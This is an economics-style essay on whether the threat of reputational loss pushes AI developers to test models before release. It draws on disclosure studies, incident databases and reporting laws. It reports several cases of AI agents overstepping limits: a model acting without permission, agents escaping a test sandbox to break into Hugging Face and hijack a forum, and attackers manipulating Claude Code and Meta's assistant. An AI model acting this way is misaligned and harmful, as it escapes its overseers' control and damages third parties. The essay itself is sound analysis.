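# Does getting caught hurt? Reputation as an incentive for caution among AI developers

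## How reputation is supposed to make a company careful

A company's reputation is what other people expect of it. A good reputation is worth money because customers pay more for products they trust, good staff are easier to hire, and investors accept lower returns. When careless or dishonest conduct becomes public, people expect less of the company, and it loses some of that value. Economists have long argued that fear of this loss can keep a company honest even where no court would. The argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers still largely decide for themselves how long to test a system before releasing it, and testing costs money and takes time.

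OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to make such a decision in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra early that month. It planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, a version better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Then its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the new model had got worse in two respects (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). It scored below its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model keeps to what people want from it. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. On 28 September, the day before its annual conference for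 software developers, OpenAI announced that it was holding the model back. Jain said in a statement that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (reported in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the next model in the line.

By waiting, OpenAI risked losing more users to competitors. Reece, a software developer, noted that the pricing and quality of Anthropic's rival model Opus 5.5 had already drawn some away. Launching was also risky. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. Another such incident, involving a model its own staff had rated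 poorly, would have been hard to explain to customers. Outsiders can't tell how much this risk influenced OpenAI. Its researchers had their own objections, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, at a time when technology companies faced pressure to answer for the abuse of their models.

Suppose OpenAI had launched anyway, and the model had then broken into a stranger's computer system while doing a task for a customer. A court might have ordered OpenAI to pay damages. The *legal penalty* is the fines, damages and settlements that regulators or courts impose. The *reputational penalty* is what the company loses, beyond those payments and the cost of repair, because its *trading partners* (its customers, investors, staff and suppliers) now expect less of it and deal with it on worse terms. Some leave. Others stay but ask for better terms for themselves, as when a customer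 wants a discount or an engineer wants higher pay to work for a firm with a bad name.

The owner of the computer system never bought anything from OpenAI and so has no business to withdraw. Harm to people in that position is *third-party harm*. It is also unclear whom the trading partners would blame. If a bank had used the model in its back office, the bank would be the *deployer*, the company that puts an AI system to use, and OpenAI would be the *provider*, the company that supplies it. OpenAI is also a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a "frontier model" for a customer's hardest projects.

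### The repeat-business argument

The idea that trust earns a premium goes back at least to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because people entrust them with precious metals. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) turned this idea into a precise condition for when a seller would keep its promises if no government or court could enforce them. The paper deliberately assumes a hard case, in which managers value only wealth, not honesty itself. Buyers can recognise the very worst goods before paying, but they cannot tell good from mediocre until they have bought.

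A seller in this position can make the cheap version, charge the price of the good one and pocket the difference. It can do so once. Buyers talk to one another, and from the next period on nobody trusts the seller with anything they cannot inspect beforehand. The seller therefore compares two streams of money. If it stays honest, it earns a profit of A every year, indefinitely. If it cheats, it earns a larger profit, B, for a single year and nothing afterwards. At an interest rate of r, honesty is the better policy as long as

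A / r > B / (1 + r)

Reputation restrains a company less when the company discounts future profits more heavily. A company might earn $1m every year by being honest, or cheat for one year and earn nothing afterwards. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is more profitable only if it brings in more than $21m that year. At 20%, the threshold falls to $6m.

The condition implies that perfect competition will not keep sellers honest. In the textbook version, rivals push the price down to the cost of production, so A is zero. A seller with no future profit to lose will cheat even though every buyer will hear of it. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for any quality they cannot check, so the better product disappears. In Klein and Leffler's account, a price above cost keeps the better product on the market. They liken the extra to "protection money" that consumers pay to the seller only as long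 as it does not cheat.

High prices attract new firms, and Klein and Leffler argue that firms then compete the profit away by spending on things that lose their value when customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. This spending works like collateral, because the firm earns an ordinary return on it as long as it keeps its promises and loses it otherwise. Customers can therefore reasonably take heavy advertising as a sign that a firm has something to lose. Equipment also works as collateral if the firm cannot resell it at full value. By this reasoning, a frontier developer has a lot to lose, since it cannot recover the money it spent training a model if nobody will use the model. Computing capacity is weaker collateral, because the developer can rent it to someone else. A price war that left developers charging only what it costs to run their models would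 remove much of what they stand to lose.

The argument depends on repeat customers. If everyone knows which year will be a firm's last, the firm will cheat in that year. Customers who foresee this will pay only for minimum quality then, so the firm has no reason to stay honest the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler point out that uncertainty about the end date is enough to prevent this, and that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest because its future business is worth more. An AI developer whose sales double every year therefore has a lot of future business to protect, but one that believes the next model will settle the competition for good has less reason to protect its reputation, much like a firm in its last year.

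Customers must also learn of the failure and know which company was responsible. Klein and Leffler assume that news spreads effortlessly and that nobody forgets it. They acknowledge that cheating becomes more tempting when communication is imperfect or when customers who have not heard the news keep arriving. Their example of quality that a court would struggle to judge is the taste of a hamburger. Their assumption about news is much safer for a hamburger than for a language model, whose errors may look like good answers to the person who asked.

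Finally, customers need to be able to switch to another seller. In the reputation model, buyers choose freely among similar sellers and lose nothing by leaving. But a company that has rebuilt its software around one developer's AI models may be furious after a failure and still renew the contract, because moving would take a year or because the only comparable product comes from a firm it trusts no more than the first.

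### When a precaution pays

Klein and Leffler's seller knows that it is supplying something worse than it promised, and the whole market finds out. Carelessness is a different sort of gamble. A company that skips a round of tests may never suffer a failure at all, and if it does, the public may not notice or may blame someone else. Whether a precaution is worth its cost therefore depends on how far it lowers the risk and on how likely a failure is to come home. A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if

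C < Δp × d × L

C is the cost of the precaution, and Δp is how much it reduces the chance of a failure. The *discovery probability*, d, is the chance that a failure becomes public and people trace it to the company. L is what the company then loses.

That loss depends on how much of the harm falls back on the company. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005), which measured how far share prices fall when security flaws become public, gives a simple formula for it. A flaw costs a software vendor the expense of patching it, plus λ (lambda) times what it costs the users. The "internalization factor" λ is the part of the users' loss that the vendor bears through lost sales and a damaged reputation. According to Telang and Wattal, λ varies with the type of flaw, the amount of competition the vendor faces and its users' readiness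 to punish it.

Their λ covers only harm to users, and it would also take in legal liability if the law ever imposed any. For AI it helps to separate the law from the market and to count everyone who suffers. Let H be the total harm to others, F the legal penalty and λ the share of H that comes back to the company as lost business or lower value. Leaving aside the cost of repair, the loss if caught is

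L = F + λ × H

Defined this way, λ is an average over very different victims. Suppose half the harm falls on customers, who withdraw 40 cents of business for every dollar they lost, and half falls on third parties, who have no business to withdraw. Then λ is 0.2.

Suppose a developer can spend $20m on further testing before a launch, which would cut the risk of a serious failure from 5% to 1%. Such a failure would do $2bn of harm to other people, and there is an even chance that it would become public and be traceable to the developer. No regulator would impose a fine, and λ is 0.2. The tests reduce the chance of a $2bn loss by four percentage points, which is worth $80m to society, four times what they cost. If caught, however, the developer loses only a fifth of the $2bn, or $400m. Four percent of that is $16m, and since the developer would be caught only half the time, the tests save it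 an expected $8m. That is less than the $20m they cost, so it skips them.

λ would have to reach 0.5 for the tests to pay. Better detection alone would not be enough, because the developer would save only $16m even if every failure came to light. The company bears a fraction of the expected harm equal to d multiplied by λ, which here is one tenth. It will therefore buy a precaution only if the precaution prevents harm worth more than ten times its cost, and it will pass over many that are very good value.

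A fine can make up the difference. The developer breaks even on the tests when being caught costs it $1bn, so if it would lose $400m of business, the fine would have to be $600m. If all the victims were third parties and λ were zero, the fine would have to be the full $1bn. The same logic underlies a column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, about a study of financial firms by Armour, Mayer and Polo. The column argues that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against the people a firm deals with. Software vendors have mostly not faced such penalties. Telang and Wattal note that the licence a user clicks through usually limits the vendor's liability, which makes a fine of zero a fair starting point for the example.

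The rule also suggests which kinds of safety work reputation will favour. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI might invest in safety research. Delaney and colleagues expect a good name for safety to help a company attract talent and customers and to limit the damage from a large-scale incident. The benefit varies with the research. Training a chatbot on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to insult users, and insults are embarrassing failures that anyone can see and trace to the company. Delaney and colleagues see much less reputational benefit, for now, in techniques such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge, because debate is too early in its development to help with products already on sale. It is useful for supervising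 systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. In the rule's terms, d is close to 1 for an insult, but work on debate does little yet to change the chance of any failure that customers would notice.

### Delay, discounting and the gain from launching first

The $20m in the example pays for testers and computing time. For a company like OpenAI in September 2026, the delay probably costs more than that, because testing takes weeks and a model earns nothing until it is on sale. If the delay costs the developer $30m in profit that it will never recover, C rises from $20m to $50m, and λ would have to be 1.25 for the tests to pay, which means the company would have to lose more than all its victims combined. That can happen after a small, embarrassing failure that leads customers to expect worse, but it is hard to imagine after one that does $2bn of harm.

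Telang and Wattal illustrate the temptation with a saying from the software trade: "I'd rather have it wrong than have it late." They argue that this attitude made more sense when most errors that escaped testing almost never showed up in ordinary use. Now a great many people look for these errors.

Delay also weakens the incentive to test. The company pays for testing today, while the penalty for skipping it may come years later, after a failure has happened and somebody has worked out the cause. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss three years away counts for about three quarters of its face value. The developer's saving shrinks from $8m to $6m, and λ would have to be about 0.67. A young company that is short of cash, or a manager who expects to have moved on by then, will discount more steeply.

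A rival can also make testing more expensive. Suppose that reaching the market first is worth $200m more than coming second, because early customers find it troublesome to switch, and that stopping to test makes the developer ten percentage points more likely to come second. That adds $20m to the expected cost of testing. The table compares these changes, each made separately to the original example.

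| Change to the example | Cost of testing to the developer | What testing saves it at λ = 0.2 | λ needed for testing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $8m | 0.5 |
| Every failure comes to light | $20m | $16m | 0.25 |
| Penalty arrives three years later | $20m | $6m | 0.67 |
| Delay loses $30m of profit | $50m | $8m | 1.25 |
| Greater risk of coming second | $40m | $8m | 1.0 |

If the company faced the late penalty, the lost profit and the risk of coming second all at once, λ would have to exceed 2.3. The figures are invented, but they show how lopsided the comparison can become even when the harm and the benefit of the tests stay the same. Much of the added cost is not a cost to society, because when customers go to a competitor, the competitor gains most of what the careful company loses. Users who have to wait for a better model do lose something, but nothing in the example suggests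 that they lose as much as $60m, the margin by which the tests were worth having.

Waiting can also cost less than it seems. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was delaying the training of its next model for safety reasons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A single rise in a share price is weak evidence of its cause, and investors may have been responding to lower spending as much as to safety. But if they do value visible caution, a careful company gets part of its reward immediately, without waiting for a failure to show that the caution was justified. That would lower C in the rule, perhaps by enough to matter.

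### Why the market rewards safety only in part

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three OpenAI researchers some years before these episodes, accepts that markets reward safety up to a point. If a company and its customers know how safe its product is, and the customers prefer safer products and act on that preference, then an unsafe product will sell badly or at a discount, and releasing it will damage the company's reputation. In a market that worked perfectly, companies would spend as much on safety as society wanted them to. The paper then explains why AI falls short of this.

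For reputation to make a company careful, customers first need information about how safe its products are. Customers can no more judge a large neural network, whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain, than passengers can judge the software that flies an aeroplane. They could wait to see which products fail, but somebody would have to suffer the failures, which is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm. Developers also struggle to judge their own systems, which weakens the incentive even when customers are well informed. A developer that is overconfident about its model will underestimate the risk of failure and see little benefit in reducing it, however much it fears for its reputation.

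Much of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that helps courts decide whom to hold before trial. If it is biased, the accused suffer. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that no single company will answer for them. Some may fall on future generations, who cannot punish the companies responsible, and the largest may exceed anything a company could pay. These problems can lead a company to ask for regulation. Microsoft did so for facial recognition, warning that governments and businesses could use it to invade privacy or suppress political speech. Askell and colleagues explain that a seller might want regulation because, without liability or rules against misuse, safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in, even if it would rather build them.

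The last reason they give, and the one they discuss most, is competition. When several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains most, money and time spent on safety can't be used to go faster. A company that cuts back on testing improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. They can all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. They might all have preferred a slower race, but no company can slow it down by itself.

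The strength of this argument depends on assumptions that Askell and colleagues flag. One is that the first company into a market gains an advantage. Latecomers can copy its research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to become clear, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that were true of AI, companies would gain less from speed and feel less pressure to skimp on safety. Askell and colleagues also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They expect the other motives of the people who run and staff these companies to usually favour caution. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced concerns, a decision at least as consistent with those other motives as with a fear of losing customers.

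Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that older industries bear more of the consequences of their failures, because regulation, liability and self-regulation work alongside the market.

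## How failures become public and who is blamed

In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, after escaping from a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Stokel-Walker (2026) explained in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the agents had been working on a cybersecurity benchmark and pursued it far beyond what the researchers intended. Until OpenAI's role was known, customers had no reason to think worse of the company for the break-in.

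### How failures come to light

Many failures become public because a user encounters them and a journalist reports them. The 962 incidents studied in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) include a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its launch. Companies that monitor their systems automatically also rely on people to report failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

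A user can see that an answer is offensive, but discovering that a system makes more mistakes than its maker advertised requires comparing many cases, which outside researchers usually do. One incident that Richards and colleagues examined involved software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its error rate in a hospital was much higher than advertised, which no single patient could have noticed.

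Lawsuits can uncover more, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. They require a victim who knows what caused the harm and has a claim the law recognises, and they take years. But one verdict can affect many other cases. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar suits awaited the outcome.

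Employees often know of a problem long before any of these outsiders, and they can pressure management or tell the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) offers some of them protection. Late amendments narrowed the group who qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

When a company has made a specific safety promise, watchdogs can accuse it of breaking that promise without needing a victim or a leak. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments that Google had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. They complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing detailed safety information at the time. A company can avoid such accusations by promising very little, which is one reason to make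 published safety plans compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Regulators can also ask questions before anything goes wrong. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded details of testing, monitoring and safeguards from seven chatbot developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*. The answers go to the agency, and customers may never read them.

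### What the incident databases record

Three public databases try to track AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, using aviation's accident records as his model. Members of the public submit news reports, and editors decide which to include. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts public submissions. The third database is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. It is largely automated and added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD's definition requires actual harm, while the other two databases also include events that only might have caused it.

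All three databases draw heavily on the press, so they favor the surprising and controversial stories that newspapers prefer. Richards and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held almost exclusively reports in English. A few enthusiasts had also shaped its contents. Some submitters had contributed hundreds of reports, and a small team of the database's own editors had submitted many of those about ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) warn in *Whose Risks Count?* that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A little-known supplier whose victims live far from any English-language newsroom can therefore expect its failures to get less publicity than Google's would.

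Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) cautions that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anybody could report. The paper covers 1,331 incidents involving children, all of which came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms and none from a child's own account.

The number of reported incidents also rises when more people use AI or reporters take more interest, so an increase does not show that AI is getting more dangerous. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.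 Some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases, and one of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The count could also be biased downward before long. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that individual failures may attract less press coverage as AI becomes routine.

### What companies tell their investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires companies with shares on a US exchange to disclose their *material* risks to investors in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025).

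Under this standard, known as financial materiality, harm to other people matters only if it is likely to cost the company money. Its defenders argue that such harm eventually does, through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. In other words, they think the legal penalty and λ are large enough for investors to care. Critics want companies to disclose their effects on other people even if those effects cost the company nothing. Their standard is called impact materiality, and a rule that requires both kinds of disclosure is called double materiality.

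Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much AI harm the investors' standard captures. They merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026 and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and the models' labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of each. The researchers excluded 6,771 incidents because no company involved files with the SEC, and another 329 because they lacked a suitable filing before or after. For the remaining 1,901, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

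| Result | Type of risk disclosed before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful content, so the incident counts as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their income and press freedom. But Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

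The second case is typical. Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which software makes mistakes, breaks down or is successfully attacked. They covered only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. The 2% depends partly on how finely one sorts the risks. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the filings covered 42% of these social harms. But under the broad categories, a warning that a chatbot might be inaccurate would also count as a warning about damage to the whole information system. Even then, the filings covered a larger share of system failures, still 67%.

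Even the covered half is a generous figure, because nearly half of the valid matches in a sample rested on a general sentence about AI, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Companies also seem to have learned little from their own failures. The researchers counted 972 times a company began to disclose a new type of risk. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company, and 94% of the 972 came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI. Disclosure has improved as a result. The share of missed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although for social harms it was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

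Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or fewer than 2%. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found a similar rate with a different method. They searched the filings of 21 US-listed companies for mentions of 307 incidents in the twelve months after each one. Four incidents (1.3%) appeared in recognisable form, and for three more the filings mentioned only a legal consequence. In 278 cases they found general language about the same technology or kind of harm, but only 84 of those matched on both. They then read every relevant filing for 40 of the seemingly missing incidents and found no mentions they had overlooked.

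The failures that companies did disclose were mostly expensive or already being handled by lawyers and regulators. Zillow, a property company whose pricing algorithm had led it to overpay for houses, reported an effect of about $304m. General Motors reported about $478m for Cruise, its driverless-car business. Chincholikar and Chawla could not tell whether more serious harm makes disclosure more likely, because seven cases are too few. Both studies also covered only SEC filings, so they would count a failure as undisclosed if the company had admitted it only on its blog.

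The 2% for social harms does not by itself show that λ is close to zero for them, because Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. When the Turkish outlets lost their readers, Alphabet may have had no loss to report to investors, or it may have had one and not disclosed it. The contrast with discrimination and privacy suggests the first explanation. Companies disclosed those risks far more often, though still in fewer than half of the cases, and the victims are identifiable people who can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere.

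Whether a loss is material depends on its size relative to the whole company, while λ is its size relative to the harm to the victims. If an incident did $50m of harm and cost Alphabet $50m, λ would be 1, but a reasonable investor might not care because Alphabet is so large. That may be why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple in 12 of 72. A company that omitted a risk did not necessarily break the law, because companies are largely trusted to judge in good faith what is material.

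### Provider, deployer or user

Once people know about a failure, they still have to decide whose fault it was. In April 2026, hackers talked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over well-known Instagram accounts. Meta both provided and deployed the assistant, but the AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers too. Allmendinger and colleagues name only Meta, because the hackers exploited the system and did not put it into service.

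That case was fairly simple, since one company had built and run the system. The same is true of almost 45% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues examined. They did not find that clear responsibility led to a clear answer from the company. Incidents with a single company in both roles made up only 33% of those with a recorded response of any kind. The strongest public reaction often followed incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. When fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a New Jersey school, parents organised, the police investigated and politicians called for new laws, even though there was no company to blame.

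Official responses from companies were rare. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but 97% did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a direct public acknowledgement by the company responsible. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators. Others were statements that companies gave only because a journalist or regulator asked, and these often blamed somebody else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles under the names of invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher blamed an outside supplier, which had promised that humans wrote the articles. The developer of the sepsis software said that its customers could adjust the model to suit their practice. Richards and colleagues also saw tentative signs that companies respond more fully when the victim is an organisation than when it is an individual user. They had responses for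 only 48 incidents, so none of these patterns is firm.

The developer of the underlying model may go unnoticed. The streaming site Twitch temporarily banned *Nothing, Forever*, an endless AI-generated sitcom, after a transphobic and homophobic routine. The ban penalized the show, although another company had built the language model that wrote the lines. Richards and colleagues found no official response to any incident in which a third party had deployed a large developer's language model. When Allmendinger and colleagues added the suppliers of such components to their analysis, they gained only 53 incidents. But their data cover only companies that filed with the SEC, so they exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

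A bank or hospital that buys a model knows which developer made it, and can switch suppliers after a failure without saying why. The developer may lose business over an incident that the public blames entirely on its customer. But the customer first has to work out that the model was at fault, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single company sees all the signs of harm. For example, the developer may see what the model wrote while the hospital sees what happened to the patient.

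Wording also affects who gets blamed. Headlines about the Hugging Face break-in described the agent as "rogue", which makes it sound like the culprit. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. On that view, the people who should be questioned are those who set the task and built the test environment.

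### The discloser's problem

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report titled *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers got the model to take part by presenting the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign.

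The report put Anthropic's name in headlines around the world about Chinese hacking, and a committee of the US House of Representatives asked its chief executive to testify. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical detail others would need to check its claims or defend themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the aim was to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. A rival whose model could be abused in the same way could have avoided all of this by saying nothing.

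Investors' response is harder to judge. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so there was no share price to track. Five days later, Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15bn in the company. The news evidently didn't deter them, although a deal of that size must have been under discussion well before. Anthropic could also present itself as the company that had caught the attackers, which made this an easier test than an admission of its own carelessness would have been.

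A company that invests more in detecting misuse will find more of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists this as a bias in the incident figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. A reader who doesn't account for this bias will think worse of the more careful company.

Lawyers have a further reason to advise silence. To win damages, a plaintiff has to establish a harm, and an honest internal account of what went wrong could help them do so. McGregor thinks this is why companies have not contributed to shared incident records as he once hoped. He wants AI to adopt aviation's blameless reporting, in which people admit mistakes because the purpose is to prevent the next one. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, point out that this conflicts with holding companies responsible, because a company will not volunteer its failures to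 an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability, as other dangerous industries have. According to the Anti-Corruption Report, the non-profit MITRE launched a site in 2025 where companies can report attacks on their AI systems in confidence. Confidentiality protects the company that reports, but customers learn nothing from the report.

But candour can earn trust. If customers assume the worst of any company that keeps quiet, the company with the best record gains by publishing it. The next best then has to publish too, or customers will assume it is among the worst, and the same pressure reaches each company below it. Chincholikar and Chawla mention classical economic models with this result, and reasons it may fail in practice. One is that customers cannot punish silence if they don't know whether a company has anything to report. A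 quiet AI developer may have had few failures, or it may not have looked for them.

Silence can also backfire. Collins (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about a second incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki forum. The headline, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, emphasized the delay. Companies that hid cyberattacks and were found out have likewise tended to lose more market value than companies that disclosed them.

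Suppose that admitting a failure would cost a company $100m and being caught hiding it would cost $300m. A company that cares only about money will admit the failure if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. The financial case for admitting a failure is therefore strongest when it was likely to come out anyway. A company will admit failures that outsiders would never find only if it values honesty for its own sake or a law compels it to.

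### What companies must report, and who can read it

When the law requires reporting, a company that discloses its failures is at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals have to report theirs too. That may be one reason OpenAI itself called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The main laws differ in what they cover and when they take effect.

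| Law | Who reports | What they must report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same, by California's definition | 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models; providers and deployers of high-risk systems | "Serious incidents" | August 2025 for general-purpose models; August 2026 in the original timetable for high-risk systems |

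California defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Sidhu and colleagues explain that New York has adopted the same definition, after dropping an earlier version with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

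California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the governor should have accepted his earlier, broader bill. California may still go further. In November 2026 it released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

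The EU's definition is broader and includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, the reporting deadline is two to 15 days, depending on the harm. That duty may start later than the table shows, because the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone most of the rules for such systems by more than a year.

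Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish individual reports. California's emergency office is due to publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027. Regulators may learn a good deal from this reporting, but customers cannot leave a company that is not named. The new duties therefore change little for companies' reputations unless a regulator acts publicly on a report or someone leaks it.

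Cybersecurity already has public reporting. US-listed companies must tell investors about a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes building on that rule by having the SEC specify which AI incidents count as material, such as systematic model failures or errors that require a company to compensate many customers. This would publicly identify the companies behind failures, but only failures that matter to investors, and the Turkish news outlets would probably still not appear in the reports.

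### Failures that never leave the laboratory

The public heard about the agents at Hugging Face because they had reached another company's systems. If OpenAI had stopped them at the edge of the test environment, there would have been no outside victim to notice, and the incident databases, which depend on publicity, would have no record of it. Aviation and other dangerous industries systematically collect such near misses because they can reveal the same weaknesses as disasters. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses.

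Outsiders therefore rely mostly on what a developer chooses to tell them about problems found before release. OpenAI's head of safety systems described the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra while explaining why the company was holding it back, and OpenAI could take some credit for its caution. A developer that found similar faults and launched anyway would have much less reason to describe them. Outsiders can learn more from safety documents published with a new model, but the company still chooses most of the tests and writes up the results.

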